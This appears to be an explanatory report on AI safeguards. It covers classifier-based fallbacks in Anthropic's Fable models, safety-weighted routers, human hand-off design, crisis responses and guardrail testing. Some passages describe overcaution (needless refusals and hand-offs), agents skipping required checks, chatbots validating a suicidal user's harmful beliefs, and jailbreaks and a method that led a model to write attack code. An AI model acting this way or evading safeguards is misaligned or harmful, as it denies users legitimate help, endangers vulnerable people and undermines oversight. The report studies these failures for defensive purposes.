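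*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the rest of the statement, in which Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around. Keeping them robust would mean more false positives until Anthropic had improved the classifiers.

By mid-June 2026, the two companies had tried several levels of disclosure:

| Case | What the user could learn during the conversation |
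|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sensitive topics, September 2025 | The name of the active model, by asking |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology, from launch | That a switch had happened, and which model answered |
| Fable 5, language model development, at launch | Nothing |
| The same, after the reversal | That a switch had happened, and which model answered |

Hiding a safeguard from users is hardest to justify when the safeguard makes answers worse. A researcher who receives a weakened answer may conclude that their own idea has failed, without knowing to try another tool. Anthropic's argument about probing is sound, since an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. But the attacker can also learn something from the quality of the answers, so hiding the switch removes only some of the information available to attackers, and it leaves honest users with no explanation.

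### Moving the classifier's boundary

A classifier of this kind can give each request a score and divert the request if the score reaches a boundary, *t*. Let *f*(*t*) be the share of harmless requests it diverts, *m*(*t*) the share of harmful ones it misses, and *b* the share of all requests that are harmful. If a needless diversion costs a user *D* and a missed harmful request costs society *H*, the expected cost per request is

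(1 − *b*) *f*(*t*) *D* + *b* *m*(*t*) *H*.

Lowering the boundary catches more harmful requests and diverts more harmless ones. Suppose 100,000 people each ask one biology question. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Type of request | People | Diverted at the broad setting | Diverted at the narrow setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and study questions | 98,000 | 88,200 | 9,800 |
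| Legitimate research with dangerous uses | 1,980 | 1,980 | 1,881 |
| Attempts to cause harm | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 100,000 | 90,200 | 11,700 |

The narrow setting cuts diversions by 87% and avoids diverting about 78,500 harmless users, but it lets one harmful request reach the stronger model. If each needless diversion costs $1, the narrow setting is better only when that request causes less than about $78,500 of damage. Someone who expects a missed request to help someone develop a biological weapon will choose the broad setting, as Anthropic did.

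Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a "safety margin". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explains that the margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are tricks to get past safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so an attacker who uses one often gets answers to requests in the margin but not to dangerous ones.

Amazon researchers used a method that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of the method, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, which supports the company's view that the method had reached only the margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks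 the method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic announced a classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. The change let people ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and let clinicians get more help from it.

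Anthropic reduced diversions by improving the classifier rather than simply accepting more misses. A better classifier separates the groups more cleanly, so it can lower *f* without raising *m*. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research with dangerous uses. But it published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one misses more than the old one.

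Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Rewording the rules may not help much here, because a drug developer and an attacker can make the same request. Drug research can involve toxins, as when scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

### What applies to Fable 5.2

The current rules cover Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 alike. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets them out:

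| Flagged request | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with dangerous uses, such as virology or drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

Anthropic still advises against using these models for professional biology research, and tells users to expect frequent switches in cybersecurity. Kelly, writing for the vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 brought 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and is now allowed to find vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Kelly also reports that the safeguards lower performance on a coding benchmark, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser ones, scored 60.9%.

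When a Claude app switches models, it shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, so a single false alarm can affect many later answers, unlike in ChatGPT, where each switch applied to one message. Switching back may trigger the classifier again because the flagged message is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

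Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or manually send it to a weaker model. This may suit someone who would rather have no answer than a worse one, but it works badly for an overnight job because nobody is there to restart it.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that it blocked before any output appeared. It now charges for these requests in biology, distillation and language model development, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It chose these categories because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but users still pay when it flags a harmless request in one of them. A cybersecurity request blocked before any output appears is still free. Anthropic charges separately for the fallback model's answer, at the Opus rate, and gives a credit for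 the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

Professionals can apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a Cyber Verification Program, which covers models including Mythos 5.2, and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Verification gives Anthropic evidence that a classifier cannot get from the text of a request. In the cost formula, *b* is lower among verified vaccine researchers than among the general public, so the same concern about harm justifies diverting fewer of their requests.

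Cheaper models are starting to need fallbacks too. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic explains that Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and so has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. When these classifiers flag a request, Opus 5 answers it instead.

### Fallback compared with refusal

A fallback is usually much better than a refusal for a user with a harmless request. A student whose question about viruses triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a strong model, and for a textbook question that answer may be as good as Fable's. Users lose more in long technical projects, where the difference between the models matters more.

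Falling back from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 gives an attacker little more than a refusal would, apart from convenience. Anthropic also sells both Opus models directly, so an attacker whose request was refused could paste it into a conversation with one of them. Both designs protect the public equally well by denying the attacker Fable's help.

This argument depends on the fallback model being safe enough to offer on its own. Opus models have their own safeguards and may also block the request. A company would do better to refuse the request if its second-best model was also dangerous, or if it had removed the safeguards from its fallback.

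Some requests also remain harmful when a weaker model answers them. Anthropic originally planned to send all suspected distillation to Opus 4.8, but it now outright blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It doesn't explain the change, but one plausible reason is that a rival could train on Opus's reasoning too.

### Routers that weigh safety against quality

Fable's classifiers override the user's choice of model only when they detect danger. A router can instead use safety as a criterion every time it chooses a model. Most routers rank models by a single measure of quality, but the best model for a difficult mathematics problem may be poor at resisting an attack. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open models on usefulness and security. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first in security but ninth in usefulness, while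 Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth in usefulness and ninth in security.

Answer length also mattered. Qwen3-Coder-30B was most useful with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) and most secure with a limit of 120. A safe response to a harmful request is often a short refusal.

Their router, SCRouter, chooses a model and a length limit together, from 144 combinations. A small classifier first estimates the probability, *w*, that the request is security-sensitive. Two predictors then estimate how useful and how secure each combination's answer would be, *Q*ᵤ and *Q*ₛ. SCRouter combines them as

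*Q* = (1 − *w*)*Q*ᵤ + *wQ*ₛ

and picks the combination with the highest value of (1 − μ)*Q* − μ*C*, where *C* is the expected cost and the deployer sets μ according to how much cost matters.

Suppose one model scores 0.90 for usefulness and 0.50 for security, and another scores 0.60 and 0.95. If they cost the same, SCRouter picks the more useful model when *w*, the weight on security, is below 0.4 and the more secure one when it is above. An ordinary question with *w* = 0.1 goes to the first model, which has a weighted score of 0.86 against 0.64 for the second. A suspicious question with *w* = 0.9 goes to the second model, which scores 0.92 against 0.54 for the first.

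The researchers scored it on a scale from 0, for choosing at random, to 100, for always making the best choice for the request. R2-Router, the strongest competitor on familiar kinds of request, chooses among the same 144 combinations but uses one measure of quality.

| Requests | SCRouter | R2-Router |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources, all requests | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| Familiar sources, ordinary requests | 52.9 | 49.4 |
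| Familiar sources, security requests | 72.0 | 39.1 |
| New sources, all requests | 48.1 | 15.6 |
| New sources, security requests | 47.3 | 0.3 |

Most of the advantage comes from security requests. When the researchers merged the two predictors into one, the overall score on familiar sources fell by 11 points, the largest loss from removing any single part. A merged predictor mostly learns to predict usefulness, because ordinary requests are more common in the training data.

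SCRouter's weak point is the small classifier that sets *w*. It recognised 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so SCRouter treated about a quarter of the unfamiliar requests as ordinary questions. Real attackers try to make their requests unfamiliar, so results in deployment will probably be closer to the lower figure, or worse. The tests also used only single messages, so they missed risks that emerge over a conversation. Attackers can also manipulate a router into choosing a model that suits them. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that screens each prompt before it reaches the router.

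The SCRouter paper describes its system as "not a safety guarantee". Any model the router can select therefore needs its own safeguards, as the Opus models have when they take over from Fable.

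## Handing a conversation to a person

A fallback model has no more authority to grant an exception than the model it replaces, so the AI system has to hand off the conversation to a person when a case needs that authority. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as a hand-off if it transfers the customer, opens a ticket for a specialist or says that a person will get in touch. Giving out a phone number or a link to a help page doesn't count, because the customer still has to make contact.

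### What triggers a hand-off

Deployers can choose among several triggers, and each has its own weakness:

| Trigger | At the airline | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | The customer asks for a supervisor | Some customers use it to get around a correct refusal |
| Rule | The customer has already flown part of the trip | It covers only situations the deployer foresaw |
| Low confidence | It is unclear whether the insurance covers the customer's reason | Models often misjudge their own accuracy |
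| Repeated failure | The agent has asked for the same detail three times | It acts after the customer has lost patience |
| Signs of danger | The customer mentions suicide | Real cases are rare, so many alarms are false |

Benchmarks differ on whether an agent should transfer a customer who explicitly asks for a person, so the same refusal to transfer could pass one test and fail another. In an airline conversation from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent declines, the customer insists on a supervisor, and the agent makes the transfer. *XYEval* treats the transfer as giving in. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) similarly calls a transfer unnecessary if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. But *AutoMetrics* (2025), which covers automatically generated scoring rules, includes an airline rubric that gives a low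 score to an agent that fails to transfer customers who want to cancel uninsured basic economy tickets.

The deployer has to decide whether a customer's request for a person is enough to trigger a transfer. If it isn't, a customer whose case the agent has misread may be unable to reach anyone who can correct it. One compromise is to explain a refusal once and transfer the customer if they ask again. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that could support such a rule. Its software counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, and resets the counts when the topic changes. The model can propose a hand-off, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. If there are signs of danger, the system should transfer the customer regardless of the counts.

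The deployer can use the cost rule for approval requests to decide when low confidence should trigger a hand-off. If a hand-off costs $6, a wrong answer costs $60 and the person always gets the case right, the system should hand off the conversation whenever its confidence is below 90%.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models make this choice. The tasks came from records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model received a hint stating how accurate a simple rule was in such cases. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

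This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. It was 56% for the small Qwen3.5 model and 81% for the large one. According to the fitted line, two other models would escalate more than half of cases even with perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so an airline that replaced one model with another could greatly change its hand-off rate without changing its policy.

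The models also misjudged their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but its estimates were 38 percentage points too low for some loan decisions and 27 points too high for some judgements about toxic comments.

Stating the costs helped most when the model also reasoned at length. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 64.7% of the time without either aid, 75.8% with the costs stated, and 87.1% when it also reasoned at length. With both aids, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62.0% to 78.8%. After training on worked examples, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task it hadn't seen. But it had been given the accuracy in a hint, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Without the hint, the trained model scored about 84%. Airline conversations don't include such hints, so the airline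 would have to measure its system's accuracy separately for each kind of request.

### Choosing the person and passing on the case

The person who takes over needs the skills and the authority to settle the case. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at NatWest, a British bank, to sort reports of suspicious payments. The agent asks the customer questions and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, which determines which specialist team handles it. A second model looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and can direct them to a specialist team's phone line.

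In the bank's tests, more than 90% of these hand-offs were correct (precision), and the system made more than 90% of the hand-offs it should have made (recall). But the tests relied on set trigger phrases, and real customers may reveal a vulnerability less directly.

The next step is to tell the person what has happened. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes passing on the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the hand-off. Suppose an airline customer has flown the first leg of a trip and wants to cancel the flight home. The airline's policy requires a transfer, and the record could look like this:

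| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opened | 14:10 |
| Trigger | Rule: part of the trip already flown |
| Destination | Refunds desk, with authority to make exceptions |
| Deadline | The flight home leaves at 19:30 today |
| Customer | Signed in to the account that owns the booking |
| Request, in the customer's words | "I can't fly tonight, my mother is in hospital. Can I cancel?" |
| Booking record, read at 14:08 | Economy, no insurance, outbound leg flown |
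| Actions so far | Booking lookup only, no changes |
| Restriction | The agent must not cancel or refund this booking |
| Told to the customer | A person will decide, and a refund is not guaranteed |
| Decision needed | Whether to cancel the flight home, and whether to refund any of it |
| Owner | None yet |
| Attachment | Full conversation |

The record separates the customer's account from facts in the database, so the person knows what still needs checking. The restriction has its own field because a summary can weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied hand-offs between AI agents in which the first agent had identified a reason to stop. Passing on the exact state lost nothing. When a summary left an unresolved approval for the next agent to handle, a model auditing the hand-offs found information missing in 28.3% of them. A person might read more carefully than an agent,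 but can't notice a restriction that the summary leaves out.

Commercial products already pass on much of this material. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The paper notes that these features get the context to the person but don't show that the person understands it.

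The customer should know that a person will take over, roughly how long the wait will be and what information that person will receive. During the wait, the AI agent can still answer questions about baggage or ask for a missing document. The software should remove the agent's access to functions that change bookings, because otherwise the agent might rebook the flight while an employee is cancelling it.

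Once someone accepts the case, they should own it until they have recorded a decision and the customer has received it. If the connection drops, the owner should contact the customer. Without a named owner, the system may mark the case as closed because the transfer succeeded, even if nobody answered.

### Staff time and queues

Suppose the airline has 10,000 conversations a day and hands off 3% of them, and each hand-off takes 12 minutes of staff time. Staff would then spend 60 hours a day on 300 hand-offs. At a hand-off rate of 6%, the work doubles to 120 hours.

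A fairly accurate trigger can cause most of this increase. If 300 conversations really need a person and the trigger catches 90% of them, it makes 270 correct hand-offs. If it also flags 3% of the other 9,700, it adds 291 needless ones. The 561 hand-offs take about 112 hours, more than half of it spent on customers who didn't need a person.

Sixty hours of work also requires more than sixty hours of staffing. Over a ten-hour day, 300 hand-offs would keep six people busy every minute, but customers don't arrive at even intervals. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, assumes random arrivals and varying handling times. With six people, it predicts that the queue would keep growing. With more, it gives these results:

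| People on duty | Customers who have to wait | Average wait across all customers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61% | 7.4 minutes |
| 8 | 36% | 2.1 minutes |
| 9 | 20% | 0.8 minutes |

Suppose a storm doubles the hand-off rate while eight people are on duty. Each hour, 60 customers need a person but the staff can help only 40, so the queue grows by 20. After three hours, the next customer to join waits an hour and a half. A trigger that correctly identifies customers whose flights leave within the hour then helps them only if they can skip the queue.

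Waiting also changes the cost rule. If the wait costs the customer the equivalent of $24, the total cost of a hand-off rises from $6 to $30. If a wrong answer costs $60, a hand-off is then worthwhile only when the system's confidence is below 50%, rather than below 90%. The airline could therefore hand off fewer minor cases when the queue is long, and offer a callback to customers who can wait.

These figures are based on each employee handling one conversation at a time. Chat workers often handle several, which saves staff time but can slow their replies.

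### Hand-offs at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied hand-offs in a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 of 647 customer-service workers an AI agent that handled some standard requests under their supervision. The other workers handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which about 6% were simple enough for the agent.

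The agent could hand over a chat when software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities (a technical trigger) or a frustrated or doubtful customer (an emotional trigger). Workers could also step in on their own initiative. A person took over in 65% of the 11,069 agent chats that the researchers analysed.

The researchers matched each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. The table shows the differences. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

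| Type of chat | Number | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical trigger | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional trigger | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No hand-off | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and read the results as percentages, so they give 64.6% for the last reduction. The table shows the converted figures.)

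Technical hand-offs worked well apart from the extra time they took, but emotional ones did not. They tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and took less initiative than after a technical hand-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they saw little chance of repairing the conversation, and conclude that people should step in before frustration builds up.

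This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to use the agent, but not the type or timing of hand-offs. The matched chats began alike, but all the customers in the emotional group later became frustrated or doubtful, while many in the comparison group stayed calm. Upset customers might have given low ratings and returned more often no matter who answered them. A company could separate the two explanations by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a hand-off.

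Ratings alone are also poor evidence that a hand-off failed. They fell almost as much for chats that the agent finished by itself as for emotional hand-offs, although those customers were no more likely to contact the company again. Repeat contacts are a better sign of whether someone solved the problem. A deployer should track them after every hand-off, because 43% of all chats in the experiment led to a repeat contact, even though most chats never involved the agent.

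### Holding back a drafted answer

Most triggers act on the customer's message or the course of the conversation, but a request may look simple until the system tries to answer it. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose that the system should still be able to escalate after it has drafted an answer. A first check that uses little compute chooses a path, such as a small model or a search of documents. A second check examines the draft and either releases it or withholds it and escalates the case. Reasons to escalate include a failed search, conflicting sources and low verifier confidence.

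At the airline, the search might return two policy pages with different deadlines for claiming a refund. The model could write a fluent answer from either one, but the second check would hold the draft and send the question to someone who can find out which page is right. The software has to finish this check before it displays any text, so it can't show the answer word by word as the model writes it.

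RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, which Abbas and colleagues define as

*U* − λ(*C*ₐ + *C*ᵣ + *C*ₕ + Σ*pₖLₖ*).

Here *U* is the value of correctly completed requests. The costs are running the models (*C*ₐ), retries (*C*ᵣ), human review (*C*ₕ) and expected failures, where *pₖ* is the probability of a type of failure and *Lₖ* is its damage. The factor λ converts costs into the same units as value. Some harms, such as a severe medical error, have no defensible price. The framework leaves them out of the sum and caps their probability, so that lower costs can't offset more of these harms.

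The formula includes the cost of human review because a system can look reliable while depending on a lot of hidden labour. Abbas and colleagues therefore want deployers to report how many cases go to people, where those cases go and how long they take to resolve. RADE is a proposal presented without an experiment, so there is no evidence yet that checking drafts in this way catches more cases than triggers that act earlier.

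### People in distress

A person who mentions suicide may need help within minutes and may not want anyone else to know. An AI company can show a hotline number, connect the user to the hotline, alert someone the user knows, or have its own staff read the conversation.

| Measure | Speed | Privacy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline | Immediate, but the user has to call | Nobody else learns anything | Tests check whether the chatbot shows it, not whether users call |
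| Connect to a hotline | As fast as the hotline answers | The counsellor learns what the user shares | OpenAI's announcements describe no such transfer |
| Alert a parent or trusted contact | After staff review in ChatGPT | The contact learns that there may be a serious concern | OpenAI has announced the features without outcome data |
| Review by company staff | OpenAI aims for under an hour for Trusted Contact | Strangers assess a private situation | OpenAI's announcements give no error rates |

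Showing a hotline is the most common and least intrusive measure, but it does little if the rest of the reply is harmful. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested deployed chatbots with simulated users, including a teenage girl who expressed suicidal thoughts. In one conversation, Grok 4.3 gave two crisis lines but validated her harmful beliefs in the same reply. That reply would have passed a test that only checked for a hotline number. Gemini described a suicidal wish as a "desire for peace", then suggested distractions without referring her to anyone. These single cases don't show how often such replies occur.

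Long conversations present another risk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested one model on seven known risk factors and found that the model seemed to withdraw as users disclosed more of them, and often failed to acknowledge what users had said. OpenAI, by contrast, estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. But the results it showed came from conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions, so they mostly measure whether the model kept refusing, not whether it helped the user reach a person.

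*Between Help and Harm* (2025) sorts more than 2,000 messages from 12 public datasets into six kinds of mental health crisis. It then separately scores whether a model recognises the crisis and how appropriate its response is, from harmful to fully appropriate.

ChatGPT also has two kinds of alert. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one, for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. If software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

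OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult as their contact, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Staff then decide whether to alert the contact. The alert says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, but includes no details or transcript.

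Human review reduces false alarms but needs staff at all hours. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. For every million users covered, staff would have to review about 6,300 cases a week, of which only 1,350 would be real. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than 1,000 hours, and a backlog would delay the urgent cases.

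OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be wrong and argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. This is persuasive if the parent can help. An alert could make things worse if the parent is abusive or causing the distress. A teenager who expects an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot without turning to anyone else. Trusted Contact largely avoids the first problem because the user picks the contact and can remove them at any time.

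Because the feature is optional, it protects only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer who created a new account in September saw no mention of it. When she asked about it in voice mode, where it isn't available, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave NPR no figures. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not accept a chatbot's suggestion to name someone.

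Calling the emergency services is the most intrusive option. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* reported that OpenAI did not automatically notify the authorities, for privacy reasons. When it launched parental controls later that September, the company was still working out when to notify them, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

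### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year.

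The law requires a referral, but not a transfer to a counsellor or an alert to a relative. Users harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the law would not cover the airline's agent.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. An ordinary airline support agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, monitor them, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

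Article 14 concerns the people who supervise a system and gives customers no right to speak to one of them. It also doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

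## Testing whether the guardrails work

The airline's agent now has a rule check on cancellations, a verifier for consent, a router and a way to hand customers to staff. The airline can start by testing single rules, where tests take little effort and the cause of a failure is obvious, and work up to testing the whole system on live traffic.

| Stage | What the airline tests | Example of a failure |
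|---|---|---|
| Paired cases | Requests that differ in one fact | A cancellation runs 24 hours and one minute after booking |
| Simulated conversations | Requests that should end in an action or a refusal | The agent refuses an eligible customer |
| Unusual honest requests | Harmless requests that look odd | A filter blocks a customer who asks to "kill" a booking |
| Adversarial customers | Lies and persuasion | The agent accepts an invented approval |
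| Faults | Timeouts, bypasses and retries | A denied call succeeds on the second try |
| Observation | Guards judge live traffic without acting | A guard would have blocked hundreds of valid requests |
| Retesting | All of the above, after any change | A new model ignores denials |

### Cases on either side of a rule

Each pair of cases should differ in one fact, and that fact should change the verdict.

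| Condition | The cancellation should run | It should not run |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the booking | 23 hours 59 minutes | 24 hours 1 minute |
| Insurance | It covers illness, and the customer is ill | It covers illness, and the customer's plans have changed |
| Trip flown | No part of it | The first leg |
| Ownership | The signed-in customer owns the booking | Someone else owns it |
| Consent | "Yes, cancel it" | "Yes, I see" |

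A pair tests a rule only if no other fact decides the case. If the older booking in the first row is for business class, the policy allows the cancellation anyway, so the pair doesn't test the 24-hour rule. Writing the pairs also exposes gaps in the policy, such as what should happen at exactly 24 hours.

Tests of ordinary code take milliseconds, so developers can run them with every build. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a tool that does this for agents written in Java, checking the arguments and order of their tool calls. In one example, the rules allow only a direct lookup in a catalogue, so an agent that searches the catalogue first fails the test even if its answer is right. The process owner has to decide whether the extra search is acceptable.

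The person who writes the test cases should work from the policy without looking at the guard's code. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers planted 50 silent failures in an agent's runs by removing exactly the tools that their two audit rules look for. The rules found all 50, but the way the failures were made guaranteed that result. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't extend to other silent failures.

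### Conversations that end in action or refusal

To test whether the agent finds the right next step after a denial, which paired cases don't show, the airline needs simulated customers and a test database, as in τ²-bench. The customers should make both eligible and ineligible requests. Some conversations should include several actions because, as *Compositional Policy Violations* warns, every step can pass its own check while the whole run breaks the policy.

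*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four rule checks on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, success on a single attempt rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Without the checks, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so a deployer monitoring only error messages would have missed them.

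The researchers also examined each check separately. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but another was right only 5% of the time. The overall improvement had hidden this difference. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a check had blocked a call and by 5.0 points on the other 24, a change small enough to be chance. A large gain on tasks where no check blocked a call would have suggested that something other than the checks was responsible.

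Tests should count needless hand-offs as failures too. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models in six domains. In the three τ²-bench domains, the forbidden tool that agents used most often was the transfer to a person, which they used for customers they should have helped themselves. But across all six domains, the most common failure was leaving out a required tool call.

### Skipped checks in runs that ended well

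An agent can skip a required step and still reach the right result. Suppose a customer says, "I booked this morning", and the agent cancels the ticket without looking up the booking. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct and the test passes. The same agent might cancel a month-old ticket for a customer who lies.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, built an audit for such cases. For every call that changes data, it does the following:

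1. It runs the guard code that ToolGuard, the policy-to-code system, has generated for that function.
2. It notes each lookup the guard needs, such as the booking's date.
3. It searches the earlier conversation for that lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
4. If it finds neither and the run ended correctly, it records a near-miss.

The researchers ran six agents on a corrected version of the airline tasks, four times per task. The near-miss column below counts only runs in which the agent tried to change data.

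| Agent | Failed runs | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% | 8.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed least often but had more near-misses than three agents with much worse scores, so a good success rate doesn't show that an agent checks carefully. Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status before moving a customer onto it.

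The audit also needs testing. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code that searches the conversation, the audit matched these labels exactly. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote it, the audit reported near-miss rates of 17% for one agent and 20% for another, because the code failed to find lookups the agents had made. Errors in ToolGuard's code would also distort the results.

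A near-miss matters less if a rule check reads the booking record directly, since a lie about the date would fail anyway, and more if no code enforces the condition. A verifier doesn't necessarily make agents more careful. In successful airline runs that called for an action, Kang and colleagues found that, without a guard, 25.4% of data-changing calls lacked a required lookup, compared with 32.5% with PolicyGuard and 15.6% with PolicyGuide.

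Audits that cover more kinds of rule find more violations. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), about 27% of the tasks GPT-5 completed successfully involved at least one violation, as did 78% of the airline tasks a Mistral model completed successfully. But many violations are trivial. In 449 of the 723 instances in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the rules but doesn't necessarily affect the booking. The airline should therefore sort violations by the harm they could have caused.

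### Honest customers with unusual requests

Test customers should include people who ask to cancel a trip because of a bomb threat at the destination or because the passenger has died. A guard that reacts to alarming words may turn them away.

Standard tests for needless refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, contain single chat messages, as *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) points out, so they don't test whether an agent refuses halfway through a task. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that recent models do so well on the classic sets that these are close to saturated. The airline therefore needs its own test cases.

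Someone then has to judge whether each refusal was justified. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, does this with ordinary checks of policy and authorisation where they are enough, and uses a language model to judge the rest. The airline should also log whether each refusal came from the model provider's input classifier, the model itself or a filter on the finished answer, because rewriting the system prompt would help only if the model itself refused.

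Text from outside can also make an agent refuse needlessly. To test for this, the airline could add a false warning, such as "security hold, do not change", to a booking note. A good agent would check the booking's actual status before refusing.

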